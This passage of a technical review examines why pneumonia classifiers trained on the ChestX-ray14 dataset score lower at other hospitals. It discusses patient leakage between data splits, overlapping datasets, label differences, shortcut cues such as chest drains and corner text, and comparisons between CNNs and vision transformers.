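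Controlled tests that train the same network on both kinds of split are hard to find for pneumonia on ChestX-ray14. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) has a suitable design, for chest X-rays combined with patient records. One of its protocols divides the images into five parts regardless of patient, and another keeps all of a patient's images in the same part. Each protocol chooses its validation images by the same rule as its test images.

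Developers use validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so patient overlap with the training data matters there too. *Deep Generative Classifiers for Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Chest X-ray Images* (2018) used the official patient-disjoint test list, then divided the remaining images at random into training and validation data. If that split was by image rather than by patient, the validation score was too high. The test score would not be inflated, but the team might have stopped training too late or chosen a worse model.

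### The official split

The NIH first released the images without a split, so teams made their own. No patient appears in both lists of the official split, which came later, but the patients in one list are very different from those in the other.

| | Training and validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 86,524 | 25,596 |
| Patients (approximate) | 28,000 | 2,800 |
| Images per patient (approximate) | 3 | 9 |
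| Images labelled pneumothorax | 2,637 (3.0%) | 2,665 (10.4%) |
| Images labelled pneumonia | 876 (1.0%) | 555 (2.2%) |

The approximate figures follow from Gündel and colleagues' observation that test patients have about three times as many images each as training patients. The pneumothorax counts come from the data that Pedersen and colleagues used, and the pneumonia counts from matching the label file to the two lists.

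Pneumonia is about twice as common in the test list as in the training list, and pneumothorax is more than three times as common. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 70 per cent would have a precision of 2.3 per cent at the training prevalence of pneumonia and 4.9 per cent at the test prevalence. A threshold chosen on the validation images will therefore not give the same precision on the test images.

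The table gives AUROCs from two groups that trained the same type of network on the official split and on random splits by patient. Baltruschat and colleagues' random-split figures are averages over five splits, and their network also received the patient's age and sex and the X-ray view.

| Network | Finding | Random split by patient | Official split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gündel and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | Pneumonia | 0.765 | 0.731 |
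| Gündel and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | Mean of 14 | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Baltruschat and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Pneumonia | 0.767 | 0.703 |
| Baltruschat and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Mean of 14 | 0.822 | 0.795 |

The pneumonia score is 0.03 to 0.06 lower on the official split, although neither split puts the same patient in both training and test data, so the drop must come from the choice of patients or from chance. Someone comparing a random image split with the official split could easily mistake this drop for the effect of leakage.

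Gündel and colleagues' 0.841 may also come from a favourable split. Across several random splits by patient, their average over the 14 findings was 0.831, with a standard deviation of 0.019.

The official test list may be harder for several reasons. AP images make up 57 per cent of it, which reflects how many of its patients were bedridden. Gündel and colleagues add that labels in long series are inconsistent, because doctors often order a follow-up X-ray to answer one question, such as whether a collapsed lung has expanded. The radiologist may answer only that question, and the software then records the other findings as absent.

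The official split also leaves fewer images labelled pneumonia for training than a random split would. Its training and validation list has 77 per cent of all the images but only 61 per cent (876) of those labelled pneumonia. A random split of the same size would have about 1,105.

Accuracy measured on a patient-disjoint test set can still look more precise than it is. The official one has 25,596 images from only about 2,800 patients, or about nine per patient, and images of the same patient are not independent. If a network misreads a patient's scar as pneumonia, it may repeat the mistake on every image of that patient. Researchers who calculate a confidence interval by resampling images treat these mistakes as independent, so the interval is too narrow. Resampling whole patients avoids this.

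### Larger effects in eye and brain scans

Researchers have measured the effect of leakage directly in other kinds of medical imaging, and it is often large. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) studies optical coherence tomography scans, which use light to show tissue in cross-section, and compares splitting them by image with splitting them by scan or person. Splitting by image raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for chance, 1 for a perfect classifier) by 0.08 in a dataset of breast tissue, by 0.43 in a dataset of retinal scans, and by 0.12 and 0.07 in two versions of another retinal dataset.

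A brain MRI scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look nearly identical. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) reports that Yağış and colleagues split such slices at random between training and test data and found that this inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29 to 55 per cent across four datasets. The same paper cites a review by Wen and colleagues, which found that more than half of the Alzheimer's studies it surveyed may have had some form of leakage.

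The gap may be larger in these fields for two reasons. Slices of one scan come from a single session, whereas a patient's chest X-rays may be taken days or years apart. All slices of a patient's brain also have the same Alzheimer's label, so a model can get the label right just by recognising the patient, but a patient's pneumonia label can change between X-rays. The figures are not directly comparable with the AUROCs for ChestX-ray14, because accuracy and the Matthews coefficient depend on the threshold and the mix of cases.

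*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) shows how often a split can put images of the same patient in both training and test data. It examines brain tumour collections that reuse a set of 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, about 13 per patient. The study traced 201 test images in one of these collections back to that set, and 192 of them (95.5 per cent) had another slice from the same patient in the training data.

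Even a careful comparison of splits does not measure leakage alone. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compares a split by patient with a split by image on the same 3,064 slices, keeping the number of images and the mix of classes the same in each part. It notes that changing the split also changes which images are used for training and testing, so the difference in scores is not purely an effect of patient identity.

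The retinal study *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* has a way to reduce this problem. When a dataset contains photographs of both eyes, one eye can end up in the training data and the other in the test data. The study scores the two kinds of model on the same test images, separating patients whose other eye was in the training data from patients the model had never seen. The same design would work for ChestX-ray14, with a patient's earlier and later X-rays in place of the two eyes.

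### The same images under other names

A researcher can split ChestX-ray14 correctly and still test on patients from the training data, because several public datasets reuse its images.

| Dataset | Images taken from ChestX-ray14 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA pneumonia set | 30,000, from 12,274 patients | Radiologists' labels and boxes for opacities |
| Google's first set | 4,374 | Adjudicated labels for four findings |
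| Google's second set | 810 | Five radiologists' labels for all 14 findings |
| NEATX | 3,709 with pneumothorax | Hand-made labels for chest drains |
| ChestMNIST | The whole dataset | A repackaged copy within the MedMNIST collection |

*A survey of the impact of self-supervised pretraining for diagnostic tasks* lists ChestMNIST beside ChestX-ray14 and describes the two as identical. A reader who knew only the names might count good results on both as independent confirmation.

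The RSNA pneumonia set causes the most confusion because it shares images with ChestX-ray14 but has its own name and labels and comes from a different organisation. Its patients make up 40 per cent of the patients in ChestX-ray14, and Shih and colleagues report that one of them has 75 images in the RSNA set. Removing the shared images from the training data is not enough to prevent leakage, because other X-rays of the same people remain in ChestX-ray14.

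*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) uses the RSNA set as a "held-out hospital". Bouaziz and Chebouba trained an 18-layer CNN on unlabelled images from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, then froze it and trained a simple pneumonia classifier on its output, using 26,454 ChestX-ray14 images. On the RSNA set, the AUROC was 0.780 with this pretraining and 0.674 with a network trained only on photographs.

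Their paper wrongly describes the RSNA images as compiled from multiple institutions. All of the images come from the NIH Clinical Center, and the radiologists who relabelled them came from 16 institutions. The paper does not describe removing shared images or patients. If the 26,454 training images were a random draw from ChestX-ray14, they would include about 24 per cent of the RSNA images, and an RSNA patient with six images in ChestX-ray14 would have about an 80 per cent chance of having at least one in the training data.

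The overlap may have added little to the score. The classifier was too simple to memorise many images, and it was trained on labels taken from radiology reports but tested on labels from the RSNA's radiologists. The more serious problem is that the result doesn't measure performance at a new hospital. One variant of the network scored 0.592 on ChestX-ray14's validation images and 0.724 on the RSNA set. Differences in the labels and the mix of images could explain the rise, and the validation set had only 27 images with pneumonia. The only test on images from another hospital used 202 from CheXpert, eight of which had pneumonia.

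Overlap can also come from a model's earlier training. Pedersen and colleagues split ChestX-ray14 by patient when they studied how MedCLIP detects pneumothorax. But MedCLIP's developers had already trained it on several datasets, including the RSNA pneumonia set, whose images come from ChestX-ray14. If those images were drawn evenly from the official training and test lists, the RSNA set contained roughly a quarter of the official test images. This probably had little effect on the pneumothorax score, because the RSNA labels concern pneumonia, but no later split of the data can undo the earlier exposure.

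Patient identifiers make these overlaps easy to find, though some collections may lack usable ones. Researchers can look up patients in Shih and colleagues' matching file, or in the patient numbers that Google Cloud includes with the labels for the 810 images, and remove all their images from the training data. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* describes a team that checked the patient numbers in its data, found the same children in the training and test sets it was given, and split the images again by patient.

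When two datasets share no patient numbers, Packhäuser and colleagues suggest using their re-identification network to look for people who appear in both. A person would need to check the matches. *UK Multi-hospital Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Dataset for Patient Reidentification (2006–2019)*, RSNA's catalogue entry for a collection built for re-identification, reports that poorly aligned or cropped images in outside datasets led to false matches. ChestX-ray14 was one of the three outside datasets tested.

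## How much accuracy is lost at another hospital, and why?

In the most direct comparison for pneumonia, a CNN trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.76 on ChestX-ray14 test images, 0.74 at a Spanish hospital, 0.66 in Boston and 0.60 at Stanford. The loss averaged over several findings varies much more between studies, from almost none to a drop to chance level. No single experiment has separated all the possible causes. The best-supported causes for pneumonia are that labels mean different things at different hospitals, and that the network relies on cues, such as the X-ray view, that help predict pneumonia only where it was trained.

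### Seven networks and four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven CNNs on each of four datasets (ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest) and tested every network on all four. The CNNs were two ResNets, a ResNeXt, a DenseNet, two ConvNeXts and an EfficientNet. The labels were pneumonia, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, lung cancer and "No Finding". ChestX-ray14 has no cancer label, so they used masses and nodules instead.

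They kept only PA views and undersampled the common classes, which left 31,419 ChestX-ray14 images, 594 of them labelled pneumonia. They split each dataset by patient, with 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing. For each finding they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the training hospital's validation images, then used it unchanged elsewhere. The table gives the range over the seven networks trained on ChestX-ray14, with each score averaged over the six labels.

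| Tested on | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.58–0.77 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.56–0.88 | 0.63–0.76 |
| PadChest | 0.72–0.90 | 0.25–0.74 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.25–0.32 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.51–0.69 | 0.17–0.24 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.23–0.32 |
| CheXpert | 0.48–0.54 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.00–0.34 | 0.24–0.35 |

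The CheXpert results are no better than guessing. The counts for the six labels add up to about the number of images in each dataset, so the average prevalence is about one in six, and random guessing would give an average precision-recall area of about 0.17.

At the other hospitals, the networks classified almost every image as positive for almost every finding. On MIMIC-CXR, the ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 (these figures are from the paper's table; its text swaps them). On PadChest, the same network ranked images well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its specificity was 0.18.

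Rafferty and Rajan give no external scores for pneumonia alone, and their averages are less stable than they appear. PadChest contributed only 48 images of collapsed lung, so a sixth of every PadChest average depends on about five test images. They also trained each network only once. Among the networks trained on CheXpert, the ResNet-50 scored 0.59 on PadChest and the ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same design, scored 0.88. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the network, but a gap of 0.29 between two such similar networks suggests that chance in training also matters a good deal.

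The thinning may have raised the internal scores. It used one-sided selection, which discards images from the common classes that are redundant or close to the border with a rarer class. This was done before the data were split, so the test set probably lacked some of the hardest cases.

Other groups found much smaller losses in accuracy between ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on the same four datasets, using both AP and PA views. Chapagai and colleagues tested a CNN and a vision transformer on 720 CheXpert images labelled by panels of radiologists. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, used a small ResNet-18, trained without CheXpert labels.

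| Study | Network | AUROC on ChestX-ray14 | AUROC on CheXpert | CheXpert labels from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafferty and Rajan | Seven CNNs | 0.87–0.92 | 0.48–0.54 | Reports |
| Pooch and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 0.83 | 0.68 | Reports |
| Chapagai and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 0.86 | 0.82 | Radiologists |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Vision transformer | 0.84 | 0.80 | Radiologists |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Not given | 0.82–0.88 | Apparently reports |

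The studies average over different findings, and Bouaziz and colleagues report single values without margins of error. Even so, Rafferty and Rajan's average AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54 is the outlier. An enlarged heart is easy to see, and the network that Pooch and colleagues trained on ChestX-ray14 still had an AUROC of 0.76 for it on CheXpert. An average near 0.5 over findings of this kind suggests that something specific to Rafferty and Rajan's set-up went wrong, so it is a poor estimate of how much accuracy is usually lost at another hospital.

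### Pneumonia on its own

Pooch and colleagues trained one network on each dataset, counted uncertain mentions as negative, and kept each patient's images in one split. The table gives their AUROCs for pneumonia, with the number of training images that have the pneumonia label in the second column.

| Trained on | Pneumonia images | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
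| ChestX-ray14 | 978 | 0.757 | 0.597 | 0.663 | 0.737 |
| CheXpert | 3,274 | 0.729 | 0.762 | 0.691 | 0.727 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 12,736 | 0.766 | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.806 |
| PadChest | 678 | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.799 |

A fall in the score can mean that the network generalizes poorly or that the second hospital's images are harder to classify. Comparing scores within a column separates the two, because a network trained at that hospital was tested on the same images. On CheXpert the local network scored 0.762, so the test was no harder than the one at the NIH, and the network trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.165 lower. On PadChest the ChestX-ray14 network was 0.06 behind the local network, even though it scored only 0.02 lower than it had at the NIH. The local score can be inflated, since a local network can also benefit from shortcuts specific to its hospital.

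Networks trained on more pneumonia examples had higher AUROCs on the other datasets. The average over the three other test sets was 0.65 for the network trained on PadChest, 0.67 for ChestX-ray14, 0.72 for CheXpert and 0.76 for MIMIC-CXR, the same order as their pneumonia counts. Four networks are too few to prove a trend, but a shortage of examples could explain the weaker results. Discussions of shortcuts and labels tend to leave this explanation out, and Pooch and colleagues raise it only for PadChest.

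### What would tell the explanations apart?

| Possible cause of the loss | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that work only at the training hospital | Removing the cue lowers the score at home and raises it elsewhere | The loss is as large without the cue |
| Labels that differ in meaning or accuracy | The loss shrinks when one panel of radiologists labels both hospitals' images | The loss is as large under the panel's labels |
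| Different patients | The loss shrinks after matching patients for age, view and severity | A locally trained network does well on the same patients |
| Different image processing | The loss shrinks when the original files from both hospitals go through the same processing | The loss is as large afterwards |
| Too few pneumonias in training | A network trained on MIMIC-CXR with only 978 pneumonias travels no better than the one from ChestX-ray14 | It still travels better |

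### Does "pneumonia" mean the same thing everywhere?

The argument that labels explain the lost accuracy comes mainly from *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020). It argues that the same image can get different labels at different hospitals, whereas most earlier work assumed that hospitals differ only in their images or in how common each disease is. If one hospital's radiologists call a certain shadow pneumonia and another's call it infiltration, no network given only the image can match the labels at both. Statisticians call this difference in labelling concept shift.

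Cohen and colleagues trained DenseNets on four datasets, including ChestX-ray14, using one image per patient. They adjusted the threshold for each test set so that a badly placed threshold could not explain a drop in accuracy. Performance carried over well to other datasets for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung and fluid around the lung, and worst for infiltration. For pneumonia, the network trained on ChestX-ray14 did badly on the other datasets, and the other networks did badly on ChestX-ray14 but well on one another's data. Cohen and colleagues reason that a change in the images alone would have harmed performance on all the findings, not just some.

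That inference is weaker than it seems, because shortcuts can also reduce accuracy more for some findings than for others. Compton and colleagues, who pooled data from pairs of hospitals, thought that networks use the hospital as a cue when a disease is hard to see. Pneumonia is harder to see than an enlarged heart, so the pattern fits both explanations.

The pneumonia result rests on little data, because taking one image per patient left 168 pneumonia labels in ChestX-ray14 for training and testing together. Pooch and colleagues used many more images and found the opposite. Their network trained on MIMIC-CXR matched their ChestX-ray14 network on ChestX-ray14's own labels (0.766 against 0.757). If the NIH used "pneumonia" in a way that nobody else does, a network trained on another hospital's labels should not be able to do that.

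Cohen and colleagues also compared the original ChestX-ray14 labels with the RSNA's relabelling of the same images, and found an F1 of 0.10 for pneumonia. Much of this disagreement was inevitable, because the RSNA's readers marked any opacity that suggested pneumonia. The public RSNA set has 6,012 positive images, while all of ChestX-ray14 has 1,431 with the pneumonia label. Even if all 1,431 were among the RSNA positives, the F1 would be 0.38. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the two sets of labels mark different things than of how many original labels are wrong.

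Their last argument is that two networks from different hospitals could both score well on a finding and still disagree about which patients had it. Such networks could disagree far more than networks that differed only in their random starting point, whose agreement (kappa) was 0.75 to 0.86. They also trained a single network with a separate output for each finding at each dataset, and penalised it when the outputs for the same finding used different features. The outputs for masses, nodules, fibrosis and two other findings still used different features across datasets. They do not list pneumonia among these findings.

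Cohen and colleagues attribute the differences to how radiologists read and report, not to the software that labels the reports. MIMIC-CXR comes with labels from two programs, CheXpert's and NegBio, which they identify as the NIH's. In their sample, CheXpert's program found 2,176 pneumonias and NegBio found 2,042, and they conclude that the programs are consistent. As an example of differences between radiologists, they calculate that Google's three readers were not unanimous about airspace opacity on 10 per cent of the ChestX-ray14 images those readers relabelled.

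However, two programs can agree on a wrong label. In Rafferty and Rajan's review, two radiologists looked at 20 images labelled pneumonia from each dataset. They accepted the label for 9 and 8 of the MIMIC-CXR images respectively, and for 7 and 3 of the CheXpert images. Across all six labels, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 70 CheXpert images, and the written report supported the rejection for 61 and 64 of them. The software had often missed a "no" in the report. Researchers cannot repeat this comparison for ChestX-ray14 because its reports are not public.

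Errors on this scale could produce the whole fall in the pneumonia scores. On average the radiologists accepted 43 per cent of the pneumonia labels in MIMIC-CXR and 25 per cent in CheXpert. Take a network with an AUROC of 0.85 against correct labels, which is what CheXNeXt achieved against chest specialists, and suppose that the wrongly labelled images look to it like any other negative. The formula for random label errors, leaving out missed cases, then gives:

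- MIMIC-CXR: 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.35 = 0.65
- CheXpert: 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.59

Pooch and colleagues' ChestX-ray14 network scored 0.663 and 0.597. The match is this close partly by luck, because each percentage comes from only 20 images and the two studies used different images. But it shows that a network could lose this much accuracy without getting any worse at finding pneumonia.

If three quarters of CheXpert's pneumonia labels were wrong at random, even a perfect classifier could not reach an AUC above about 0.63 on them, yet the network trained on CheXpert reached 0.762. Either the review overstates the error rate, or the wrongly labelled images share some feature that a network trained on CheXpert learns and one trained elsewhere does not.

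Chapagai and colleagues came closest to the decisive test by scoring networks trained on ChestX-ray14 against radiologists' labels at the second hospital. The average loss on CheXpert was only 0.03 to 0.04. On VinDr-CXR, a set from two hospitals in Hanoi that five radiologists labelled by consensus, the CNN's average rose from 0.829 to 0.893, which they attribute to cleaner labels. The VinDr-CXR images are also all PA views of adults, which may be easier. A better experiment would score one network twice on the same CheXpert images, once against the reports and once against the radiologists' labels, and give the result for pneumonia. Chapagai and colleagues had only 19 pneumonia cases from CheXpert, too few for a precise figure.

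Differences in labelling cannot explain everything that Rafferty and Rajan found. The same software labelled CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but the networks scored only 0.50 to 0.58 when trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert, and 0.56 to 0.70 in the other direction. They scored higher, 0.72 to 0.90, between PadChest and ChestX-ray14, which were labelled by different software from reports in different languages.

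### Shortcuts that fail to travel

Janizek and colleagues ran the best test of a shortcut. They trained a pneumonia network to ignore the X-ray view, using two datasets labelled by the same software. Their ordinary network's score fell by 0.088 between CheXpert (Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (Boston). The network trained to ignore the view scored 0.036 higher in Boston, recovering about two fifths of that loss. Most of the remaining gap closed because the Stanford score dropped. The new Boston score of 0.739 is close to the 0.746 that Pooch and colleagues got with a network trained there, although the test images were not the same.

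The shortcut explanation predicts this result, but the result covers only one cue and one pair of hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan used only PA views, so differences in view cannot explain their accuracy losses.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a different cue in models also trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. A DenseNet trained to detect collapsed lung focused on the upper right lung, apparently because many of the Stanford cases were caused by medical procedures and tended to occur there. A ResNet that focused on a wider area transferred better. The evidence is attention maps, which show where each network focused but not whether focusing elsewhere would have changed the results.

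Researchers can also create the hospital cue deliberately with *TorchXRayVision* (2021), a software library for chest X-rays. One of its tools mixes two datasets so that half the images are positive, and lets the researcher set what share of the positives comes from each hospital. Training at several settings would show how fast the external score for pneumonia falls as the hospital becomes a better predictor of the label. Zech and colleagues ran a similar test by varying pneumonia prevalence.

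### Patients, prevalence and image processing

A difference in prevalence can't explain a lower AUROC or the collapse in Rafferty and Rajan's specificity, because neither measure depends on prevalence. The specificity must have fallen because the scores changed. Prevalence does affect how well a network's probabilities match how often a condition occurs. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, the ResNet's probabilities for collapsed lung were too low at Stanford. They fitted better in Boston, where the condition was more common (5.9 per cent against 3.5), and their average error fell from 0.080 to 0.022. For fluid around the lung, the same network's error rose from 0.100 to 0.181.

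A different mix of patients can lower the AUROC, for instance if more of the negatives have another lung disease. This was probably not the main cause at Stanford, because Pooch and colleagues' table shows that a network trained there did well on the same patients. Age does not fit the results either. Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet had an AUROC of only 0.61 for patients over 65 in ChestX-ray14, who accounted for 12 per cent of its images. That age group accounted for 63 per cent of PadChest, so the network should have done worse there than on the other outside datasets, but it did better.

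Patient mix affects accuracy in other settings. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten COVID-19 models on X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The labels came from laboratory tests, so they did not depend on how radiologists worded their reports. The models performed adequately on X-rays from a British hospital not used in training, but poorly on X-rays from Granada, Spain. They routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases. Of the 426 positive X-rays from Granada, 76 showed no visible disease.

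So accuracy can drop without any difference in vocabulary, but the labels were still defined differently. Harkness and colleagues counted a British X-ray as positive if the patient had a positive test between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it, while the Spanish set required one within 24 hours.

Image processing is the least tested of the explanations. Pooch and colleagues plotted how often each shade of grey occurs in each dataset and found similar curves only for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Those two datasets were also labelled with the same software, so either the similar grey levels or the shared software could explain why classifiers transferred well between them in that study.

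Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right for every image from ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, 99.9 per cent of those from PadChest and 90 per cent of those from CheXpert. Rafferty and Rajan suggest that networks may rely on such dataset signatures instead of signs of disease. But a signature cannot help a network trained only on ChestX-ray14 to guess the label, because all its training images share it. Images processed differently may fall outside the range the network was trained on, which would shift all its scores up or down together. An upward shift could explain why some networks call nearly every image positive at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues' CNN did the opposite on CheXpert, where its sensitivity for fluid in the lung dropped from 0.42 to 0.01, although it still ranked the images well.

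### Why a good external score proves little by itself

Two hospitals can share a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the chest-drain shortcut in both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Similarly, a pneumonia classifier that scores bedridden patients higher would pass an external test at any hospital where pneumonia is more common in those patients than in others, and fail at one like Stanford, where it is less common.

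Labels from different hospitals can also contain the same errors. The software that labelled MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert sometimes marks pneumonia as present when the report rules it out. Radiologists tend to rule pneumonia out in writing when the patient's doctors suspected an infection. A network could learn to recognise those patients, whether or not they had pneumonia, and would then score well on both datasets because their labels contain the same mistake. Testing a ChestX-ray14 classifier on the RSNA pneumonia set doesn't measure its accuracy at another hospital, because the RSNA images come from ChestX-ray14.

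Pooch and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a network on a small set of images from the hospital that will use it. Cohen and colleagues advise against this because they think fine-tuning mostly teaches a network the local labelling habits, which may not match what the images show. In their study, a network trained on all the datasets beat almost all the others, but only because its training data included images from the hospital that supplied the test. They would rather name each output after its source, as in "NIH Pneumonia", and show doctors the predictions of several such networks side by side.

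## Does the choice of model or training method matter?

Researchers have not shown that fine-tuned vision transformers rely on shortcuts less than CNNs when detecting pneumonia. The few direct comparisons on chest X-rays either did not test for shortcuts or compared networks that also differed in their pretraining. Some training methods reduced reliance on a shortcut, but the published gains are mostly for collapsed lung, fractures and heart failure.

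### How each kind of network can pick up a marker

The DenseNet-121 used for CheXNet turns a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray into a seven-by-seven grid and averages each filter's response over the 49 cells. The average preserves evidence that a shape such as the letter L was present but loses most of the information about where it was. A marker can still affect the result if a filter responds to it strongly enough. CNNs can also encode some information about position, because filters respond differently at the edge of an image.

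A common vision transformer, ViT-Base/16, cuts the same X-ray into 196 patches and adds a position code to each, so the network can use "bright shape, top left" from the first layer. It then combines the patches by attention:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₉₆v₁₉₆

Here v is the information from a patch and a is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so if they were equal, each would be about 0.005. But the network calculates new weights for every image, so one patch containing a marker can get a large share of the total. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which compute these weighted sums in parallel.

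Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, trained networks on small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, adding a white square to every image in a different place for each class. All the networks were almost perfect on test images with the square but much worse on images without it. The drop was largest for transformers and smallest for CNNs. Longer training and higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) made all of them rely on the square more.

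That experiment favours CNNs, because the square looked the same in every class and only its position predicted the answer. On an X-ray, a marker's shape can also be informative, as with the side tokens that helped Zech and colleagues' CNN recognise the hospital.

### Comparisons on chest X-rays

Chan (2024), in *Vision Transformers are More Robust to Real-World Medical Image Variations*, fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 and a transformer, DeiT-B, on the same ChestX-ray14 images. Both had an average AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79 on 25,596 test images, the same number as in the official test list. When Chan flipped, rotated and resized the test images and changed their brightness and contrast, the transformer's predictions changed less, and its AUROC was higher after most of the changes. None of these changes removes a marker or a drain, so a network could do well on this test while relying on either.

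A 2022 study by Murphy and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the choice of model affects shortcuts. According to the systematic review *Comparison of Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks in Medical Image Analysis*, DenseNet-121 was slightly more accurate than the transformer DeiT-B but more prone to hidden stratification. This means that a good average hides poor results in some group of patients, such as those with a collapsed lung and no drain. A shortcut is one possible cause, but the group may also be harder to diagnose or have worse labels.

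The team's catalogue entry, Murphy, Venkatesh and colleagues' *Data-efficient Image Transformer (DeiT-B) for Radiograph Disease Classification (chest and upper extremity)* (2026), lists hidden stratification as needing further study and describes the differences from CNNs as small and possibly of no clinical importance. Chan's study used the same two networks and came from the University of Maryland, where a member of the team worked, so the two results may not be independent.

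Results at other hospitals do not favour either design. Chapagai and colleagues trained both kinds of network on ChestX-ray14, and each lost about 0.04 in average AUROC on CheXpert. If one had relied much more on cues specific to the NIH images, it should have lost more than the other.

### An attention head that responds to corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched ViT-Base/16 for heads that focus on markers. On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, one of the model's 144 heads gave 35 per cent of its attention to a single patch there, while no other head gave any patch more than 12 per cent.

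They counted an image as affected if the head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention, per patch, as the centre of the image. By this measure, 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 158 of 200 ChestX-ray14 images were affected. When software replaced the corner text in the COVID-19 images with realistic background, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in the affected images and did not change in the others. Two other transformers had a similar head.

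The starting network was trained only on photographs, so the head existed before any training on X-rays. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found that high contrast in the corner predicted the behaviour, which suggests that the head is a general detector of sharp detail that happens to respond to text. After all the layers were fine-tuned on 200 X-rays, 121 of the 123 affected images were still affected. That is a very small training set, and the result shows only that the head still attended to the text.

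To find out whether the text influenced the diagnosis, they switched the head off in two classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned on chest X-rays:

| Classifier | Heads switched off | Predictions changed, affected images | Predictions changed, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels including pneumonia, trained on CheXpert | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Same classifier | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Pneumonia or normal, trained on children's X-rays | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% |

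If the classifiers had relied on the head to read text, switching it off should have changed more predictions for the affected images. It did not, and the last row represents a single changed image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information and hide the effect. But the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the classifiers made little use of the text.

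Removing the text from the images and checking whether the diagnosis changes could separate the two explanations, since this takes the cue away from every attention head at once. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report what removing the text did to attention, but not what it did to the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test on a CNN by swapping the side markers of two images, and its output changed greatly. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on both a CNN and a transformer trained on the same pneumonia data.

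### Architecture or earlier training?

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) gives the best comparison of performance with and without a cue, using chest drains as the cue for pneumothorax in CheXpert. In the training data, three quarters of the pneumothorax images showed a drain and three quarters of the other images did not. The models were then tested on one set in which every pneumothorax image had a drain and no other image did, and on a second set in which no pneumothorax image had a drain and every other image did.

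| Network | AUROC, drain points to the right answer | AUROC, drain points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on photographs, fully fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| MedSigLIP, pretrained on medical images, frozen | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight, pretrained on medical images, frozen | 0.898 | 0.642 |

The last two networks are transformers, and Kina and Petersen trained only a small classifier on top of them. All three networks relied on the drain, the CNN by far the most. The CNN's AUROC of 0.226 means that it usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with an untreated pneumothorax. But the networks also differ in their earlier training and in how much of each was fine-tuned, so the gap cannot be attributed to architecture.

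Studies that keep the architecture fixed show that earlier training matters. In Palepu and Beam's experiment with printed symbols, misleading symbols did much less harm to a CNN that had first learned to match X-rays to reports than to the same CNN trained on labels. Bouaziz and colleagues compared two starting points for a small CNN, a ResNet-18, which they then trained on ChestX-ray14 labels and tested on CheXpert:

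| Starting point | Only the last layer trained | Last block of layers also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Unlabelled chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.88 |

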